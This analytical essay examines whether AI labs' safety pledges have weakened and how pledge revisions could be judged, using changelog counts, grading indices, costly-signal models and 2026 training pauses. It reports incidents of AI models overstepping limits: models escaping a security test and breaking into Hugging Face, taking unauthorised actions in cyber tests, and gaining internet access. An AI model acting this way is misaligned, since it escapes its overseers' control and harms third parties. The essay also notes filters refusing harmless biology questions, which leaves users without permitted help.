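| Company | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 |

If every addition counts as a tightening, the share of changes that loosen commitments falls to about 48%. That count is too generous, because some additions only say that a company "may" do something. But excluding all additions would be unfair to a company that replaces an old rule with a better one, since only the loosening would be counted. The companies have mostly weakened their existing promises while making new ones. Many of the additions described in their own changelogs concern reports and procedures, which take staff time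 but rarely stop a launch.

The choice to count changes, revisions or companies matters just as much. If 306 independent changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 230 weakenings would be far below one in a billion. But changes in the same revision usually come from the same few decisions. Nine of the twelve revisions mostly weakened existing commitments, and the probability of at least nine doing so by chance is about 1 in 14. Six of the seven companies mostly weakened theirs, and the probability of at least six doing so by chance is 1 in 16. The evidence for a tendency is real but modest, and it doesn't show whether the cause was commercial pressure or rules that began too strict.

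Zhu's coding has weaknesses too. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, and versions of Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first coding and carried out the checks. Under the coding rules, a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as a weakening. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share of changes coded as looser from 75% to 70%, so they do not explain the result.

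The companies were also less open about weakening rules than about strengthening them. Their announcements failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If a vague mention of the general subject counts, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. So companies usually mentioned the area in which a rule had weakened, but often didn't make clear that it had weakened. Zhu does not infer intent, since the staff who write announcements may simply be proud of what is new.

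Zhu has published the full coding sheet, so someone could now run a better test by also rating each change for how much the commitment would have cost the company. If the commitments simply began too strict, the company should have loosened cheap and expensive ones about equally often. Commercial pressure would instead have led it to loosen the expensive ones more often.

### Grades that measure something else

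For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

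| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |

The reviewers found that all four companies had weakened their pause pledges, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade did not change, and its framework still received the highest mark. The grades measure how good a company's practices are at one time, so a company can break its most important promise and keep its grade if the rest of its work is better than its rivals'. The written finding is therefore more useful than the grades for judging the direction of change.

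The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and often cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Small differences between grades mean little, and OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's tables but as a C+ in one passage of its text. Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers run and modify their models. Different reviewers might well have given different grades, but anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the old and new texts.

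### Tightening after an incident

The index closed too early to include the largest tightening on the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the following month that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

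A new model called Astra was approaching the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI could have moved the threshold, but according to its *Path to Astra*, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the existing one, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

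By November OpenAI was monitoring its models in most uses, including every internal use that involved tools, and had restricted their internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also paused some training.

This record roughly matches the skewed example, with several relaxations in quiet years and a sharp tightening after an alarming event. It is good evidence that OpenAI's rules can still change in ways that cost it money. It is weaker evidence of why they change, because a company that cared only about its business would also have tightened security after breaking into another company's systems. Most of the new measures are also just current practice, so OpenAI can drop them without breaking a promise. Outsiders will have better evidence that OpenAI learned from the incident if it writes the measures into the revised framework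 and keeps them after public attention has moved on.

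## Whether costly choices show that a mission is intact

OpenAI spent time and computing power on its new safeguards, and Anthropic's leaders say they have also made sacrifices for safety. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Sacrifices are better evidence than assurances, which a company can give without losing anything. But a company can also profit from looking principled, so an outsider has to consider what it gained from a sacrifice as well as what it gave up.

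### When a sacrifice is informative

A costly signal is an action that reveals a goal because an actor without that goal would find it too expensive. Suppose a company can hold back a product at a cost of C. Holding it back brings any company a benefit R, mainly by improving its reputation with customers, recruits and regulators. A company that still holds its mission also places a value V on the added safety for its own sake.

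A company that has drifted gains R − C from restraint, while one with its mission intact gains R + V − C. Restraint tells the two apart only if the drifted company would lose by it and the other would not:

R < C ≤ R + V

The table uses invented figures, with C = 3 and V = 4.

| | R = 1 | R = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to a drifted company | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 |
| Gain to a company with its mission intact | 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 | 3.5 + 4 − 3 = 4.5 |
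| Who holds back | Only the company with its mission intact | Both |

The restraint costs 3 in both columns, but when the reputational benefit is 3.5, an outsider can infer nothing about motive from it. The signal can also fail because restraint costs too much. If C were 6 and R were 1, even a company with its mission intact would lose 1 by holding back, so an outsider should not treat a lack of restraint as proof of drift.

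Outsiders rarely know R. Suppose they think it equally likely to be 1 or 3.5, with C still at 3. A company with its mission intact would hold back either way, while a drifted one would do so only if R is 3.5, which has a probability of one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.5 = 2 in favour of an intact mission, so someone who began at even odds would now put the probability that the mission is intact at two thirds. Holding back is thus some evidence of an intact mission even when outsiders can't tell whether it also served the company's interests.

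Amodei's theory of a race to the top suggests that R is often large, since he calls its effects on recruits and customers "very strong". If he is right, even a company with no mission would have good commercial reasons to adopt the same practices. That would be good for safety, but it would make Anthropic's sacrifices weaker evidence of its motives.

### Nine charges and nine sacrifices

Amodei gave his most detailed defence of Anthropic's record in October 2026, in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. On 19 October, after Anthropic had responded to criticism of its draft federal bill, Calvin wrote that the company was still not addressing the central issue. He listed nine things that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings about AI. Amodei replied two days later. Mowshowitz reproduced the list and summarised the answers.

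| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business that predates the call to slow down |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3.0 of the RSP, without the unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
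| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfigured test and not misaligned goals for hacking by Claude | Could have been handled better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place", after a White House accord on superintelligence | Could have been handled better |
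| A draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it hard for the government to block a model | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three, though Mowshowitz read him as thinking that a well-run company will make some mistakes of this kind. Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, and claimed that they far outweighed Calvin's list. He also pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every one of them. The right-hand column below gives possible ulterior motives, but nobody has shown that they were the real ones.

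| Amodei's decision | Likely cost | What any company might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility | Rules that also bind rivals |
| Strict filters on biology | Customers lost to less strict rivals | Less chance of blame for an attack |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | Sales and part of a technical lead | Prestige, and time to cut running costs |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Friction with opponents of regulation | Influence over future rules |
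| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government business | Popularity with consumers and staff |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Friction with chip suppliers | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Sales | Goodwill in Washington |
| Publishing long reports on its models and their risks | Staff time and awkward findings | Trust from business customers |
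| Contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | Less for other shareholders | Goodwill shortly before a share sale |

Amodei's point is fair as a warning to critics, since someone who explains away every good act has stopped learning from the evidence. But the strength of a selfish motive matters more than whether one exists. Filters that frustrate biologists are better evidence that the mission is intact than a gift of stock just before a public offering, even if the stock was worth more, because few people admire a company for the filters, while the gift earns praise at a useful moment.

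Both men also chose their own examples. A large company makes hundreds of significant decisions a year, so even a mediocre company could supply nine that look noble and nine that look cynical. Amodei can't show that his list outweighs Calvin's without a common scale of cost, which neither list has. A fairer sample would follow a rule chosen in advance, such as including every model release and every contract above a certain size.

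Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's decisions came at substantial cost and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A company that had no alternative has given up little, so even the most convincing examples of costly choices need to be checked for such constraints.

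### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which were its most capable at the time, in February 2026. According to Constantin, Amodei said that the company waited until June to release them generally because it needed stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic described the public version, Claude Fable 5, as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would block responses in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, and that its weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead in most cases.

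Amodei estimated that the wait had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An announcement from Anthropic in October allows a rough check. It said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the ability, so it had kept Mythos off the general market for about half of its lead over that rival. Its lead over American companies may have been shorter, in which case the wait used up a larger share of it.

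Anthropic may also have waited because it was short of computing power. Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had given investors this explanation for the delay. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that explanation, but there is some support for it. WaveSpeed, a vendor of AI services, described a leaked draft in which Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to run and said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release.

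A shortage of chips would have reduced the cost of waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that demand for Mythos would have brought in an extra $400 million a month. A four-month delay would appear to cost $1.6 billion, but if Anthropic had only enough chips to serve a quarter of that demand, it gave up $400 million. A company might need four months for safeguards and also four months to improve efficiency, so both explanations for the delay can be true. Even then, the shortage would mean that the company lost much less revenue by waiting for the safeguards.

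The delay could also have improved Anthropic's reputation, because calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in less than three months, the company went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to offering a public version. This is quick enough to arouse suspicion, although the new filters are a plausible explanation.

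The government was a further constraint. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Mowshowitz cites Fable 5 as a case where the authorities in practice took a model down first and argued about it afterwards. If Anthropic's leaders foresaw such trouble, an early release would have been worth less to them.

The decision to hold back Mythos is therefore moderate evidence of an intact mission. The cost was probably large, but at least two other motives supported the same decision. It is also evidence only about release, because a company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic did not announce a waiting period on such use until November.

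### Biology filters and the Pentagon

Anthropic's biology filters bring it less praise. Constantin reports Amodei saying that biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The filters hurt the company every day by making Claude decline harmless questions, though less now that blocked questions go to a weaker model.

Amodei justified the filters by citing worrying results from trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. He also pointed to cases where Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons. Anthropic had already accepted the cost of such filters in 2025, while the danger was still uncertain, which is a better sign that its mission is intact than accepting the cost once the danger was clearer.

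Even a purely commercial firm would want some filters, because a company whose product helped someone start an epidemic might not survive the lawsuits. It would probably make them about as strict as its competitors'. If rivals' salespeople are right that Anthropic's filters are stricter than that, the extra strictness is better evidence that its mission is intact than having filters at all. Outsiders could measure the difference by asking each company's model the same harmless biology questions and counting the refusals.

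When Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, it immediately lost government business, and an angry administration could have penalized it further. The gain to its reputation was unusually easy to see. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal. But people who download a free app may never pay for it, and Anthropic could not have been sure of their support beforehand. The model depends on the benefit a company expected when it decided, which here was probably much smaller than the benefit it received.

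OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the same customer, which makes a comparison possible. An outsider can learn more from two companies that choose differently under similar conditions than from one company choosing alone. But the conditions were not identical, because Anthropic had marketed itself on safety and had more reputation to lose by giving in, while OpenAI stood to gain the business that Anthropic gave up.

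Anthropic also rewrote its RSP in February 2026, dropping a limit on itself. That limit might have cost it far more than the limit on its customers, which it kept even though doing so was already costing it money. A single verdict on whether the mission was intact that month would hide this difference.

### Pauses with a trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

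| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Incidents disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| OpenAI, August | Its models broke into Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
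| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

A pause is weaker evidence of a company's motives when it follows a public incident. Carrying on as before risks another incident, as well as anger from regulators and staff, so almost any management would find restraint attractive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing huge share offerings.

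A company's sacrifices beyond the obvious response are more revealing. Axios reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features until they met set security criteria. Nolan says these moves began in April, before the incidents became public, so they were not simply damage control. However, some of the work would have paid for itself, since customers also want a reliable product.

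OpenAI's September pause deserves at least as much credit as Anthropic's summer one. The trigger was smaller than the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models instead of only selected training. But the earlier break-in had left OpenAI under scrutiny, and ignoring a second containment lapse weeks later would also have been commercially reckless.

Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, welcomed the August pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act "proactively", before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's November delay was the first to be presented as proactive in that sense.

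### The delay in November

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, and might wait longer if its progress fell short.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the availability of existing models. Anthropic went on selling them, so any loss of revenue would mostly come later. The pause on general releases, which Eadicicco reported the same day, could cost money sooner if it kept a finished model off the market.

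Reassigning staff may set a company back more than delaying a release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came largely from the teams that build its models. A company can make up a few lost weeks by working faster afterwards, but this is harder if the people who would do the work have been reassigned.

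Investors seemed to like the news. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. At the share sale's $1.5 trillion valuation, that rise would be worth about $105 billion, which could easily exceed the cost of a six-week delay. On that measure, R was greater than C, and a company whose mission had drifted would also have delayed.

The share price is a noisy measure, though. Amodei proposed new legislation in the same essay, and unconfirmed rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Either could have moved the price, as could the rest of the market. The company also couldn't have counted on a rise, since investors often sell when a product is late.

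Anthropic had other reasons to want good publicity, so it stood to gain more than usual from a visible act of restraint. Its critics had published the CAIS statement less than two weeks before, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Lotz pointed out that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

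Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's account of its original schedule. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement for discussion in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. Computers not used for pretraining can also do other profitable work. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after so public a statement an employee would probably expose a sham. Records of what the computers did from November to January would be better evidence on this than either commenter's guess.

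A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, considered the staff transfers a real sacrifice but suggested why restraint had become easier. He thought Chinese companies were falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to copy, and that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by a similar amount that autumn. This is speculation, but a short delay does less harm to a leader than to a company that is level with its rivals, so the same delay by a company in second place would be stronger evidence that its mission is intact.

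The delay is therefore some evidence that the mission is intact, though weaker evidence than its length suggests. There may be a better test in January. If Anthropic has not met its new standard by then and postpones again, it will give up more and receive less new praise, particularly if a rival has caught up.

### Sacrifices over misuse and over control

Most of the costly choices on Amodei's list, including the biology filters, the delay of Mythos and the refusal to the Pentagon, limit how other people can misuse Claude. Calvin's complaints are mostly about how fast Anthropic is building AI that can improve itself, and what the company would do if it lost control of that AI. Both men could therefore be right about their own examples.

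Commercial incentives differ between these risks. When a customer misuses a model, victims and regulators can often trace the harm to the company that supplied it, so preventing misuse protects the business. If a whole industry gradually builds systems that nobody can control, no company can save itself by slowing down alone, and doing so puts it at a commercial disadvantage. In the model's terms, R is usually higher for restraint over misuse. V may differ too, because a company can still care about bioweapons after convincing itself to race towards self-improving AI. Restraint over one risk is therefore not necessarily evidence of restraint over the other.

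The November measures come closer to the disputed risk, since Anthropic partly wanted the time for alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the next. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model helps build its successor, so Anthropic has accepted about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he wants for everyone. The shorter wait is consistent with the company's view that some safeguards make sense only if rivals match them. But it also means Anthropic gives up little, so the promise mainly shows that the company can build such a rule into its work.

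In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that careful engineering with moderate caution would be enough for the hardest problems. If he is right, an entirely sincere company could make every sacrifice on Amodei's list and still do too little.

### Pausing without a pledge to pause

In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was still arguing against a pause by a single lab. The company said a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in several countries to stop together and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Five months later, it delayed its next model by six weeks without any such agreement. The delay is compatible with the company's argument because it is much smaller than a general halt. Anthropic can still say that acting alone has limits, but it can no longer say that doing so is pointless.

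The delay is also evidence in the dispute over version 3.0 of the RSP. Some critics feared that once a pause was optional, Anthropic's leaders would never decide the time was right for one, but they did within about nine months. Because Amodei presented the delay as a proactive choice, it is stronger evidence of the company's priorities than reluctant compliance with a rule would have been. Version 3.0 did keep some narrower duties to delay. If one of them applied in November, the delay would be weaker evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether one did.

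A company that can choose when to pause can do so when pausing costs it least. With R = 1 and V = 4, as in the first example, a drifted company would pause voluntarily only at a cost of 1 or less, while a company with its mission intact would pause at any cost up to 5. A voluntary pause that costs 3 is therefore good evidence that the mission is intact, but it gives no reason to expect a pause that costs 8. Neither company would choose that pause, so only a binding pledge could secure it. Karnofsky had feared that the old security requirements could stop Anthropic's work for years, and a six-week delay doesn't show what its leaders would do if safety required a delay that long.

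## How to write a pledge whose later revision can be judged

A binding pledge could make a company accept a costly pause it would never choose, but it could also make the company stop when stopping does harm. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures of November 2026 as first steps the company hopes "to formalize over time". Whoever drafts the formal version will have to decide how hard it should be to change, and how outsiders could tell a good reason for changing it from a convenient one.

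### A rule with a price for breaking it

Governments face the same trade-off between credibility and flexibility in monetary policy. If a government can loosen policy whenever it likes, people have little reason to believe its promises about inflation, but if it can never depart from its commitment, it cannot respond to a crisis. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann proposed that the government hand policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keep the power to overrule the banker at a cost. The cost should be high enough to discourage overruling in normal times and low enough to allow it after a severe shock.

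The same idea applies to an AI company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a safety rule is worth 2 to the company when its only motive is sales, and 10 in a real emergency, such as a disaster that only its next model could help prevent. The company breaks the rule whenever it would gain more than it would lose by doing so.

| Cost of overriding | Commercial temptation (worth 2) | Real emergency (worth 10) |
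|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| 5 | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| 12 | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |

If breaking the rule costs 5, the company breaks it only in the emergency, and any cost between 2 and 10 would have the same effect. Nobody has to define an emergency in advance or decide whether one has arrived. An outsider who sees the company pay learns that breaking the rule was worth at least 5 to it.

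The payment shows how strong the reason was, but not what kind, since a large enough contract could also be worth 10. Commercial temptation can outgrow a fixed price. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. If the temptation grew in proportion, it would have risen from 2 to about 8, and a price of 5 would no longer have deterred the company.

A company will also look for the easiest way out of a pledge. If rewriting the whole policy is easier than invoking an escape clause, the pledge is only as hard to break as the policy is to rewrite. Under version 3.0 of the RSP, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Karnofsky needed a year to get his rewrite through, so changing the policy is evidently harder than these rules suggest. But outsiders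 could not see the resistance to the rewrite at the time, and they cannot count on similar resistance in future.

Embarrassment and resignations already discourage companies from weakening their pledges. Karnofsky thinks the old policy got most of its force from staff knowing that their leaders had publicly backed a goal, so that anyone who endangered it met objections. Lawsuits could be a further deterrent. Amodei argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that had dropped a safeguard shortly before an accident might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. But liability is uncertain and arises only if something goes wrong.

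### Four versions of an escape clause

An escape clause can also require a company to do something difficult in order to use it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains the earliest suggested wording, which would let a company continue scaling if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other means of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that the catastrophic risks were immediate and came partly from its own systems.

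That admission would have invited regulation, alarmed customers and helped anyone who later sued. METR did not list the public among those the company must tell, but a company could hardly tell its whole staff this and keep it secret.

In its first RSP, Anthropic ruled out the most tempting excuse, that other companies' models are dangerous too. A footnote on how it would classify its models said that the catastrophic risk from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It made an exception for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening its rules and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

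The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It did not require a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

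Version 3.0 has no such clause because it makes no general commitment to pause. Its provisions about competitors instead require Anthropic to delay when it clearly leads or has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk.

If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its Risk Report must still compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

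| Version | Condition for proceeding without the safeguards | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Unacceptable risk from others, with all other remedies exhausted | A dated admission that scaling is unsafe, and a record of lobbying |
| First RSP, 2023 | Extreme emergency | Whether a reckless actor existed, and the case Anthropic made |
| Second RSP, 2024 | A rival at a threshold without equivalent protection | The rival's test results and safeguards, Anthropic's acknowledgement of risk, and its lobbying |
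| Version 3.0, 2026 | None, unless a competitor provision applies | A comparison with rivals and an account of lobbying, if Anthropic relies on their risks |

Each version of Anthropic's policy made it easier to proceed. An outsider could learn more about the company's reasoning from a version 3.0 Risk Report than from the brief acknowledgement promised in 2024, but no longer has a condition to check. Under the second RSP, critics could have asked Anthropic which rival had passed which threshold, and Anthropic would have been in breach if it could not name one.

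### Changing the policy early or invoking the clause late

Anthropic could have kept the second clause and waited to see whether it needed it. Karnofsky preferred, for several reasons, to change the policy early.

He thought staff would have had two incompatible plans, because the new Roadmap sets ambitious but achievable goals, while the old policy called for whatever would make the risk low. Managers would have had to stress that the Roadmap came first, which would have weakened the old requirements anyway. This is a real difficulty, but companies often work towards one target while observing a separate limit. A firm can aim for a profit target and also promise its bank to keep its debts within a fixed limit. Version 3.0 itself contains two standards, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning.

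Karnofsky also expected that nobody would have been alarmed if Anthropic had invoked the clause in the political climate of early 2026. Other developers would then have learned that they could scrap their pledges without consequences. He may have been right about February. But in November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, around the time a company still under the old policy would have had to pause or invoke the clause. By then its chief executive was publicly asking for a slower pace, and more politicians were calling for restrictions. Admitting at that point that scaling was no longer safe might have had much more effect. Karnofsky could not have known this in February, but the chance that the climate would change was a reason to wait.

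He believed a last-minute change would look worse to other companies than a principled revision, and that the last minute might come soon. An early revision gives people more warning, but it also lets a company avoid the conditions attached to the clause. Anthropic did not have to show that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and in version 3.0 it said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. If it had waited and invoked the clause, outsiders could have checked its claims about rivals against the facts.

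His strongest reason was that the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day. Waiting would have prolonged that. Whether a strict pledge has this effect depends partly on how the company writes it.

### Stating the evidence in advance

The simplest improvement is for a company to say, when it makes a pledge, what evidence would justify changing it. Suppose a company that is really updating cites evidence from its own list 70% of the time, since it will sometimes learn things it did not foresee, while a drifting company, which changes its rules when they become inconvenient, does so only 20% of the time. A change that cites listed evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 in favour of updating. A change that cites none has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, in favour of drift.

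Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome before seeing the results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials. Other things changed over those years, but the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing which outcomes to emphasise after seeing the data.

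Listing the conditions for revising a pledge does little good if they are almost certain to occur, such as "increased competition". OpenAI's clause on rivals is better because the company must confirm that the risk has really changed before adjusting its requirements, but OpenAI does not say what would confirm it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would lead it to believe that. He could give an example, such as two independent teams finding that a model had concealed dangerous goals in every test the company uses.

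Anthropic has an early chance to try this. It has said it will begin pretraining its next model in January if it has met a higher standard of security and alignment. If it publishes that standard before then, outsiders will be able to judge whether it started because it had met the standard or because it had waited long enough.

### Putting dates and numbers on forecasts

Many of the reasons companies give for changing a pledge are predictions, such as what rivals will do or which safeguards they can build in time. A company could publish the probabilities it assigns to these predictions when it makes the pledge, and update them every six months. If it later revises the pledge because its expectations changed, its published forecasts should have moved before its policy did. If they had not, the reason it gives is either one it already had when it made the pledge or one that mattered little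 to the decision.

Anthropic has made rough forecasts of this kind. In September 2023, it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become difficult constraints "in the next year or two", and it switched on the safeguards 20 months later. Its record on the next level is worse. In May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy still required protection against state-backed thieves at the higher research threshold, and Anthropic said it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had begun pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, and in February 2026 the company said it could not commit to such protection alone.

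The May revision mainly amended a footnote, so Anthropic may have kept the sentence from an earlier version without reconsidering it. A dated probability would have been harder to overlook. If the company had put its chance of success at 80% in May and 10% the following February, outsiders could have asked what it had learned in between. If the figure had been 10% all along, they would have known the pledge was at risk long before the company dropped it.

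Companies can game forecasts by predicting only easy things or by answering 50% to everything. Scoring helps with the second problem. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A company that always answers 50% will therefore have a visibly mediocre record. The second RSP required forecasts of how much further training might improve a model's test results before the next round of tests, but Anthropic called them informal and aimed only to make them reliable enough for judging risk.

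### Notice before loosening

A company could promise to announce any loosening of its rules 90 days before it takes effect, while remaining free to tighten them immediately. Staff and critics would then have time to examine the reasons, and the company could not easily remove a rule just as it was about to apply.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. If the company had been required to give 90 days' notice, an edit announced that day would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic would have had to announce it by February, delay the model, or meet the wider standard at launch. A company could have given notice in time if it was acting on a settled view of the threat, but not if it noticed the problem only as the launch approached.

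A company could easily avoid giving notice of a loosening by calling it a clarification, or by combining it with some stricter rules and calling the whole revision neutral. Someone outside the company should therefore decide which changes need notice. A company could also give notice of many loosenings it might never use, but a long list would itself be informative.

Existing law offers only partial models. US federal agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but they can skip the wait if the rule relieves a restriction, because the wait is meant to protect the people who must obey the rule. A safety pledge protects everyone else, so it needs a waiting period when its restrictions are loosened. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify a material change to their safety framework within 30 days of making it, which gives outsiders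 an explanation but no chance to object beforehand.

### Approval by people without shares

A lab could let people who would not profit from loosening a pledge veto the change. If they approve 80% of well-founded changes and 30% of merely convenient ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of updating. Anthropic's trust has a vote on some Risk Reports, but the board only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy itself.

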